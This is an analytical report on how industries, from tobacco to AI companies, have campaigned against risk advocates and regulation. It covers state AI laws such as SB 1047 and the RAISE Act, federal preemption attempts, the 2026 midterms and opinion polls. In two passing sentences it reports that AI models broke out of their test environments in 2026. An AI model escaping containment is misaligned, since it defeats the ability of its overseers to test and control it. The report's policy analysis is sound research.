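Timing is the easiest evidence to find. If a legislature drops a bill soon after a campaign begins, the campaign may be the reason, but companies start campaigns when a vote is near, so the two would often coincide anyway. Text that officials copied from a campaign is better evidence, though an official who has already decided may borrow a convenient sentence. Officials also give their own reasons, which are most believable when they are unflattering. The best evidence comes from comparing similar places where companies did and did not campaign,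 although companies may choose to campaign where they expect to win.

*Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, identified the coalitions that lobbied on a sample of rules and checked whether each one got what it wanted. Including the coalitions that failed helps because most accounts of industry influence start from a success and work backwards.

Even when a campaign clearly worked, its portrayal of risk advocates may have contributed little to its success. The companies funding it are usually also paying lobbyists, donating to candidates and filing lawsuits, so it is rarely possible to isolate the effect of the insults.

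### From tobacco to the internet

| Case | What the industry wanted | What happened | What its campaign probably achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Quality Act, 2000 | A way to challenge agencies' science | Congress passed it | The law itself, which proved weak |
| State preemption of local smoking rules, 1980s and 1990s | To stop cities going further than states | Many states agreed | A great deal, mainly through lobbying |
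| New Zealand's tobacco law | To stop it | Parliament passed it in 2022 and repealed it in 2024 | Unclear |
| DDT | To keep selling it | The EPA banned most uses in 1972 | Some delay at most |
| California's Proposition 37, 2012 | To defeat labels on genetically modified food | Voters narrowly rejected it | Probably the result |
| Federal food labelling law, 2016 | To override Vermont's labelling law | Congress did so, but made disclosure compulsory | The override, at a price |
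| Net neutrality, 2017 | To end the rules | The FCC repealed them | Very little through the comments |

The Data Quality Act lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official who had worked as a consultant for Philip Morris, helped write it. Congress passed it without a hearing, as a short passage in a huge spending bill, and so few people noticed that its supporters didn't need to persuade the public. The act did less for the industry than its critics feared. In 2006 the Fourth Circuit, which had thrown out the tobacco companies' case against the EPA, ruled that the act gave outsiders no legal right to accurate information.

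State preemption laws did more than insults to limit local smoking rules. Once a state had barred its cities from passing stricter rules, local campaigners could not get them even by persuading city officials. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the industry could not win locally against activists he regretted having called "health Nazis", so it took the fight to state capitals, where they could not match its lobbyists. By his account, access to legislators worked where the insult had not. The industry did much worse with voters. In 1994 Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure that would have replaced local smoking rules with a weaker state law, and 71 percent voted against it.

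Of the cases in this report, New Zealand is where officials sounded most like the industry. Its 2022 law would have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the number of shops selling them and banned sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands opposed it, and a "Save our Stores" campaign posed as a community initiative. A new coalition government announced in late 2023 that it would repeal the measures, and did so in February 2024. *Looking back and planning ahead* compared the companies' submissions with politicians' speeches. The companies had called the law prohibition, and the associate health minister, Casey Costello, accused the previous government of moving towards "an untested regime with a focus on prohibition".

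The researchers, who supported the law, acknowledge that it is hard to document how tobacco companies lobby politicians, and that politicians may have used the industry's arguments unintentionally. The government also had another motive, as its finance minister said that revenue from continued tobacco sales would help pay for tax cuts. This reason is probably true because it is unflattering, and it would have applied even if the tobacco companies had said nothing. But removing the nicotine was popular even among people who had voted for the coalition, so the government was not simply following its voters.

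The chemical industry's attack on Rachel Carson did not prevent a ban on DDT. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963, the year after *Silent Spring* appeared. The EPA banned DDT nine years later, in 1972, but the agency had existed for only eighteen months, so the industry's campaign explains at most part of the delay. By then Americans were using about a sixth as much DDT as in 1959, and the manufacturers had less to defend.

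There is stronger evidence that companies opposing labels on genetically modified food changed the outcome. In September 2012 a poll for the Los Angeles Times found 61 percent of California voters in favour of Proposition 37. Food and seed companies spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and the measure won 48.6 percent of the vote in November. Ballot measures often lose support as voters hear about their drawbacks, but the result was so close that the spending probably decided it. Similar measures lost narrowly in Washington and Oregon over the next two years, again after opponents heavily outspent supporters. Opponents in California ran advertisements warning of higher grocery bills and strange exemptions, and saying that a trial lawyer had written the measure to enrich trial lawyers, but nobody can tell which of these messages swayed voters.

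Vermont's legislature passed its own labelling law, which took effect on 1 July 2016. Congress overrode it before the end of the month, and the timing leaves little doubt that Congress was responding to Vermont's law. But the federal law made labels compulsory, when the food industry had wanted them to be voluntary. It did let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

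The fake comments on net neutrality probably changed nothing. Ajit Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and announced his plan to undo them in April 2017, before most of the comments arrived. The commission repealed them that December by three votes to two, along party lines. The presidential election had decided the matter by giving Pai's party the majority. A later commission restored the rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the commission lacked the power to make them.

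### What comments to regulators achieve

Genuine comments also change rules less than commenters hope. US agencies must consider the comments they receive, and a court can strike down a rule if they do not, so agencies have a reason to mention comments whether or not they act on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes a study by the political scientist Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. He found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. A citation in a final rule is therefore weak evidence that the comment influenced it.

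The remaining third is not all influence either, since an agency may have planned a change before it read the comment. Fan and Yao (*Who Gets Heeded?*, 2026) tried to estimate influence more closely by dividing the EPA's proposed rules into separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and using a language model to match them with comments. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others.

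That may not be influence, because some rules attract both more comments and more rewriting. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). This result is compatible with comments having either no effect or a large one. Most of the obligations that the agency revised had drawn no comments. The agency was about as likely to revise an obligation that someone had supported as one that someone had opposed.

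Copied wording is a more direct sign of influence. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision in a final rule. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the rule had adopted specific phrasing from the comment that was missing from the proposal, and in 35.4 percent the agency had rejected the comment's suggestion. The adopted phrases may not have changed the policy. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted substantive changes.

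*Public Pressure* finds that public interest organisations, not companies, mobilise most public comments, and that 100 organisations account for more than 80 percent of them. How a group frames its argument may matter more than how many letters it collects. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 draft rules with their final versions and found that agencies more often changed a rule to address unfair burdens when groups had raised that concern. This does not prove that the frame caused the change, because groups may choose to raise fairness on rules where the agency is already willing to consider it. The finding also concerns arguments about who suffers harm, so it does not show whether attacking an opponent's character works.

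Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Businesses cited mostly websites, and cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites.

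Tran and her colleagues see this as a conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence. More charitably, companies may leave citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A count of citations also misses what a company knows from running its own systems, which may be the most useful thing it could tell a regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* could not measure whether any of the evidence had an effect, because many of the requests have not led to a rule. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a count of citations does not cover.

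### State AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test it for catastrophic risks and be able to shut it down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and might miss dangerous small ones. Both the industry and academics with no product to sell had made the same objection, so his wording does not show who persuaded him.

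Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown requirement. In the Policy Dystopia Model's terms, the opponents of SB 1047 had delayed and weakened regulation but had not defeated it. They were not solely responsible for this outcome. Newsom had asked a panel of experts for advice after the veto, and its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommended transparency and incident reporting. Some advocates of AI rules could count SB 53 as a success too, because it is close to the process regulation that Casper and his co-authors had called for.

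New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. AI companies had lobbied for a weaker law, and the changes moved the bill closer to what they wanted. But Hochul would have asked for much the same changes if she had only wanted New York's rules to match California's.

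New York's RAISE Act applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The state attorney general has created a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's new AI oversight office is still small; it made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which resembles the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

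The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on the most advanced AI, including Illinois, whose law takes effect in 2027. Leading the Future was founded to prevent this sort of patchwork. Its campaign may have made the laws milder, but it has not stopped them.

### The attempts at federal preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order against such laws, but it cannot repeal them, so the industry still needs Congress to override them.

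In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return for the freeze, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced two audits a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

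By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, though they think the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

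The concessions expected in exchange for preemption have grown sharply. In 2025 its supporters offered the states no federal safety rules in return, and fourteen months later negotiators were discussing a power to keep models off the market. The strictest parts of the drafts may not survive. If they do, the single national rulebook the industry campaigned for will be stricter than the state laws it replaces.

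### The 2026 midterms

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These figures total slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge counted. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a friendlier nominee.

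After that both networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

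Success rates in such elections can mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, little better than chance. White, who tracks and criticises the industry's political spending, had reported the day after the vote that cryptocurrency and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so little about AI can be inferred from the total.

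Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an interest in saying so, and its description leaves out Bores's defeat and the losses of most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His judgement is more credible because OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, although OpenAI also has reason to play down the importance of an unpopular super PAC that has become tied to its name.

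The results are weak evidence about whether attacks on risk advocates persuade people. Many of the advertisements, such as Koltai's "MAGA warrior" example, never mentioned AI or the people who warn about it. Republicans also did badly across the country, for reasons that had little to do with either network. Klaassen and colleagues observe that AI was rarely the main issue. Where it did matter, voters were often angry about data centres near their homes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats to win, but someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill and have no opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

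A super PAC can also influence policy when its candidates lose. If a state legislator saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores and decided not to sponsor an AI bill, the election results would not show it. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the primary, and whether those planning to run for Congress became more timid than the rest. Leading the Future's opponents could have had the opposite effect, since Public First showed that it would spend heavily to defend a legislator who regulated AI.

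### What the public thought after the September attacks

Polls ask about AI directly, so they are a better guide to opinion than election results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks after the Trump administration turned on effective altruism, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Other pollsters found much the same in October:

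- 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).
- Most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).
- 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, in an AP-NORC poll described by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

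Such questions make agreement easy because they mention a safeguard but not its drawbacks. They were also asked in a single month, so they can't show whether opinion had changed. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and only 12 percent wanted less. Navigator works with Democratic pollsters, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) as well as Democrats (74 percent).

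The attacks on advocates therefore did not turn the public against regulation. But support might have risen by more than six points without them, because the same ten months included Jacob Coxon's resignation and the news that AI models had broken out of their test environments. An experiment could settle this by showing some people a warning about AI and others the same warning with the claim that billionaires had paid for it, then asking both groups what they thought of a particular bill.

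The argument about China seems to have persuaded the government more than the public. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump has nevertheless cited rivalry with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown, and any law Congress passes before 2029 will need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

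## Whether the comparison with tobacco holds for AI

People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies are usually relying on an argument from analogy, which has three premises:

1. Cigarette companies and their allies accused people who warned about smoking of junk science, zealotry and worse.
2. The warnings were true.
3. AI companies and their allies make the same charges against people who warn about AI.

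Some people conclude from the comparison with tobacco that the warnings about AI are probably true too, while others conclude only that the charges against people who warn about AI deserve distrust. The comparison supports the second conclusion much better than the first.

### What a familiar charge reveals

An industry's attack on a warning is weak evidence that the warning is true, because companies have little reason to attack true warnings far more often than false ones. A false warning can reduce a company's sales as much as a true one. When campaigners wrongly said that genetically modified food was unsafe to eat, the industry's defenders called them anti-science too.

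Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 warnings about new technologies are true, and that companies make the usual charges against 90 percent of the true warnings and 80 percent of the false ones. They will then attack 270 true warnings and 560 false ones, so about 32.5 percent of the warnings under attack will be true. Someone who thought a warning had a 30 percent chance of being true should hardly change that estimate on hearing the charges. The table keeps the other assumptions and varies how often companies attack false warnings.

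| Share of false warnings that companies attack | Chance that an attacked warning is true |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 30 percent |
| 80 percent | 32.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 43.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 66 percent |

Nobody knows the real rates, because measuring them would take a list of past warnings that included the forgotten false alarms.

If companies would make the same charges against people who warn about a technology whether or not the warning was true, the charges give readers almost no reason to doubt the warning. The charges could still be true, though, and readers should judge the speaker's other arguments separately. Someone who calls campaigners "doomers" may also be right that a bill would miss small but dangerous models.

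If AI companies' internal papers acknowledged a danger, as the cigarette companies' papers did, they would support a warning about AI far more than insults like those used against people who warned about tobacco. A company has little reason to privately admit a danger that doesn't exist.

### Two academic comparisons

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared how tobacco and technology companies fund universities. The title alludes to Philip Morris's Whitecoat Project, replacing white coats with computer scientists' hoodies. They used the history of tobacco to identify four benefits that companies get from funding academics: a responsible image, influence over universities, influence over what individual scientists study, and a way to find academics who will take their side. They then looked for examples of each among technology companies.

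"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the published records of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. Including past jobs and support during graduate school raised that number to 32 of 33.

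These numbers show that financial ties are common, but not that companies sought out the people who study AI's harms. The share with grants or awards was also 58 percent among all professors working on AI. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with industry money wrote anything different from the others. The highest figure counts even a student internship from many years ago as a tie.

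Some of Abdalla and Abdalla's parallels have the same weakness as the argument from analogy. In 1954 cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement" in over 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration. Abdalla and Abdalla liken the statement to Mark Zuckerberg's admission to Congress that Facebook "didn't do enough" to prevent abuse. But a company that sincerely regretted its mistakes would have said much the same.

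Abdalla and Abdalla, one of whom had been an intern at Google, call their comparison with tobacco "both polarizing and imperfect". They acknowledge that they can't prove technology companies intend to manipulate academics, because no lawsuit has produced the necessary documents, and that most people think these companies have done more good than harm. They chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, after academics who read early drafts insisted that peer review would protect research from its funders. Tobacco is a useful counterexample, because medical research had peer review too. But the gut reaction comes largely from the millions of deaths smoking caused, which are not evidence about AI.

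When a group called Campaign for Accountability criticised Google's payments to academics, Google questioned the work because its competitor Oracle funded the group. Google evidently shares its critics' view that funding can distort research, at least when the money comes from someone else.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied a wider range of conduct. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can shape regulation to serve their own interests, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. Pairs of researchers read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common argument from companies and officials was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest.

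Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments, and cigarette companies made similar ones. But these arguments are about policy, and none of them attacks the people who warn about AI. The closest is the claim that lawmakers don't understand the technology. The study therefore gives little support to the third premise of the analogy, which concerns accusations against advocates.

The totals also depend heavily on which articles the team chose. It took 25 from a collection of articles about capture that researchers had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. Each article had two readers, who initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on none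 in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, as is normal, but another team might have settled them differently.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their method can't separate cynical arguments from honest ones, since a minister who sincerely believes that a rule would stifle innovation uses the same words as one repeating a lobbyist's script. The University of Edinburgh's press release *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* announced that AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco". Birhane's team had drawn on tobacco research to build its list, so it was bound to find some resemblance. The team did not apply the list to news about other industries, such as farming or banking, which might have produced a similar count. Several foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate, fund the Dublin laboratory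 where Birhane works, and the paper urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

### Where AI differs from tobacco

By the early 1950s, researchers had compared lung cancer patients with other people and found that the patients smoked more. Nobody can study the risk of human extinction from AI that way, so warnings about it depend on reasoning about future systems and on what current ones do in tests.

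Other harms from AI resemble those from tobacco more closely. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, and that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. Like a smoker with cancer, a teenager harmed by a chatbot is an identifiable person hurt by a product that a company sells. If AI has a Big Tobacco moment, it may come from these cases, but that would not show whether more advanced AI could escape human control.

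*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) went further, arguing that people should become more sceptical about runaway machine intelligence because, after sixty years of discussion, none of the events that would have to come first had happened. The argument was weak even then, because for most of that time computers were too limited to threaten anyone, so nothing would have happened whether or not the fear was sound. It has also become outdated since AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026, though escaping a test is still far from causing extinction.

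The heads of AI companies also issue warnings. In May 2023 several signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". No head of a cigarette company said anything comparable about smoking in the 1950s, and AlgorithmWatch points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. The third premise is only partly true, because AI companies are on both sides. Even within OpenAI, the chief executive signed the statement while the president helps to fund Leading the Future.

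Anthropic's funding of AI safety advocacy has a loose precedent in the tobacco industry. Philip Morris International created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World while building a business in alternatives to cigarettes. Each company paid others to talk about the dangers of a product it sold and presented itself as the responsible firm in its industry. Health campaigners distrusted the foundation because Philip Morris went on selling cigarettes. Anthropic invites the same suspicion as long as it builds more powerful AI, although the work it funds may still be sound.

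In the American dispute over secondhand smoke, companies attacked a federal agency's warning, whereas federal officials have themselves attacked people who warn about AI. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many governments have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that they will be more secure if they drop safety rules and win the race to build AI. Companies may have taught them this, but an official who fears China can reach the same belief independently, so an official's use of a familiar charge is weak evidence of a corporate campaign.

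The comparison with tobacco is weakest on evidence from internal documents. Guest (2026) says in *We've been here before!*, a web page on parallels between AI and tobacco, that there is much to suggest that AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public. The hardest part of that claim for outsiders to prove is that the companies know they are doing so. A few internal documents have emerged, such as the leaked instructions in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" when writing about AI. Lawsuits may produce more, as they have for social media. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* mentions a newly unsealed court filing that accused Meta of tolerating widespread sex trafficking on Instagram.

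A full archive could embarrass AI companies by revealing that executives who reassure the public are privately afraid, as in the tobacco cases, or that executives who warn of extinction don't believe their own warnings.

### The view that extinction is the industry's own frame

Some critics agree that AI companies behave like tobacco companies but think that warnings of extinction are part of the deception. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against harmful uses of automated decisions, argues that cigarette makers held off regulation by asking for more research into current harm, whereas AI executives do so by pointing to disasters that haven't happened. In both cases, it argues, governments neglect the people the product is already hurting.

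AlgorithmWatch's main evidence is timing. Documents on the risks of AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating an AI Act aimed at documented problems such as discrimination, executives began to warn of catastrophe. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated their warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Several executives, including Elon Musk, had called for a moratorium on new language models in March, but none stopped building them.

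Warnings about AI can also help to sell it. Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a machine able to end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful. Mulgan (2026) writes in *The AI distraction playbook* that this creates a problem for company leaders. They have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, but the more it does, the less sense it makes to leave private companies in charge. Mulgan says they get around this by supporting interesting but limited projects, such as university ethics centres and safety tests, instead of legislation. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the more immediate danger is letting AI's builders decide how to govern it.

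*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) makes a global version of the complaint. It accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risks entirely, but objects to wealthy countries treating them as the most important ones. It points to misinformation in Kenya, which was doing damage before chatbots existed. People there have good reason to ask why a speculative danger should come first.

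*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a narrower argument, with better evidence, that companies can use AI safety techniques to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. It doesn't claim that the techniques fail. Yew and Judge both have ties to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches AI safety, so they are hardly hostile to the field.

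Their best example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Leading developers have promised to add safeguards if these tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level, which assumes that the tests are reliable. Yet OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of such tests was "nascent". A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the same immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in response to California's SB 1047. Both companies, along with Google and Microsoft, also help pay for outside research on evaluations.

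If the tests are good enough for a company to decide whether a model is safe to release, they seem mature enough for a law to require. A company could reply that it can revise its own policy in a week, while a legislature may take years to amend a bad law. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a law could largely avoid the problem by requiring testing and letting a regulator update the methods.

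Yew and Judge document what companies said and what they stood to gain. AlgorithmWatch makes a claim about motive without internal documents to support it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious alternative explanation for AlgorithmWatch's timeline, because the release made AI's progress visible to everyone, including people who then became frightened. The warnings also did not get companies a lighter law in Europe. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but the final act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks.

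SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, also tests the theory. Companies that wanted to confine regulation to remote dangers should have welcomed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that much of the industry fought the bill as hard as it could. Companies may be willing to discuss extinction but not to be regulated over it, which would fit Yew and Judge's account. But the companies that fought hardest were not always the ones giving the warnings, and a general dislike of regulation would also explain their opposition.

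Even proof that some warnings about AI were a cynical sales strategy would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. He could be mistaken, but a sales strategy doesn't explain his warning.

### Whether the warnings displace present harms

The claim that talk of extinction by AI distracts people from its immediate harms is easier to test than anyone's motives. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated various dangers.

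The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It disappeared in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably chance.

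This is good evidence about individual readers, at least after they have seen a single set of five headlines. Legislatures differ because they have a fixed number of hearings and staff, so time spent on one danger leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects research funding and regulators' attention.

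Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) address the political version of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They divide it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies steering public debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They answer that ChatGPT better explains the investment, and that executives in other industries dominated policy debates while denying risks. On legislation, Governor Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes the same season he vetoed SB 1047.

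One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The authors concede that trade-offs can exist, for instance when a rule about cleaning biased data would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Their examples show that lawmakers did not stop addressing present harms, but the examples can't show how many more bills on those harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

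Advocates of AI safety also reply that the two groups of critics have the same opponents. *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, published in Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to their cause, notes that Marc Andreessen has named both "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as enemies, and that Meta employed about thirty lobbyists while opposing regulation. A shared opponent gives the groups a reason to support rules that serve both, such as outside testing and incident reports, though it doesn't settle which problem a legislature should take up first.

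Some have begun to work together. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced in November that the consumer group and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced systems, had joined two other non-profits in suing five AI companies to stop the development of systems that spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. If the case gets far enough for a court to order the companies to hand over documents, those documents could begin to fill the gap in the archive.

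## What keeps risk advocates credible

In June 1995 Greenpeace activists who had occupied the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the deep Atlantic, took samples and estimated that it still held more than 5,000 tonnes of oil. Shell's estimate was about 50 tonnes. German motorists were already boycotting the company's petrol stations, and Shell dropped its plan on 20 June. In September Greenpeace apologised for its estimate, explaining that the activists had lowered their sampler into a pipe leading to a tank instead of the tank itself. An independent inspection then found an amount much closer to Shell's estimate.

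Much of the public believed Greenpeace about the amount of oil when it should have believed Shell. Greenpeace pointed out that it had published its estimate only days before Shell gave way, and that it objected to dumping such structures at sea whatever they contained. Both points are fair, and in 1998 governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban most dumping of this kind. Greenpeace also deserves credit for correcting its mistake and apologising within three months, since advocates who do so deserve more trust than those who defend their mistakes.

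Winning trust and deserving it are different, though advice to risk advocates often conflates them. The table separates the two and shows which advice is based on experiments and which on judgement.

| Safeguard | Does it win trust? | Does it make the advocate more reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims and prompt corrections | Judgement, from cases that point both ways | Yes |
| Refusing industry money | Judgement | Probably, going by studies of funded research |
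| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Experiments suggest it often lowers trust | Not by itself |
| Avoiding disruptive protest | Experiments suggest it helps, with exceptions | No |
| Warning people about misleading techniques | Experiments disagree | No |
| Making forecasts that can fail | Judgement | Yes, if someone keeps score |

### Alar and the disputed number

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published a report on pesticides in children's food. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* publicised it, calling Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". Schools stopped serving apples, growers said they lost more than $100 million, and the manufacturer, Uniroyal, withdrew Alar from food crops in June.

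Industry groups have cited the "Alar scare" ever since as the classic false alarm, and they have a point about the environmental group's risk estimate. The group estimated that eating Alar residues before age six would give cancer to about 240 children in a million, while the EPA estimated about 45 people in a million over a lifetime. The group relied on animal studies that the EPA's scientific advisers had judged inadequate in 1985.

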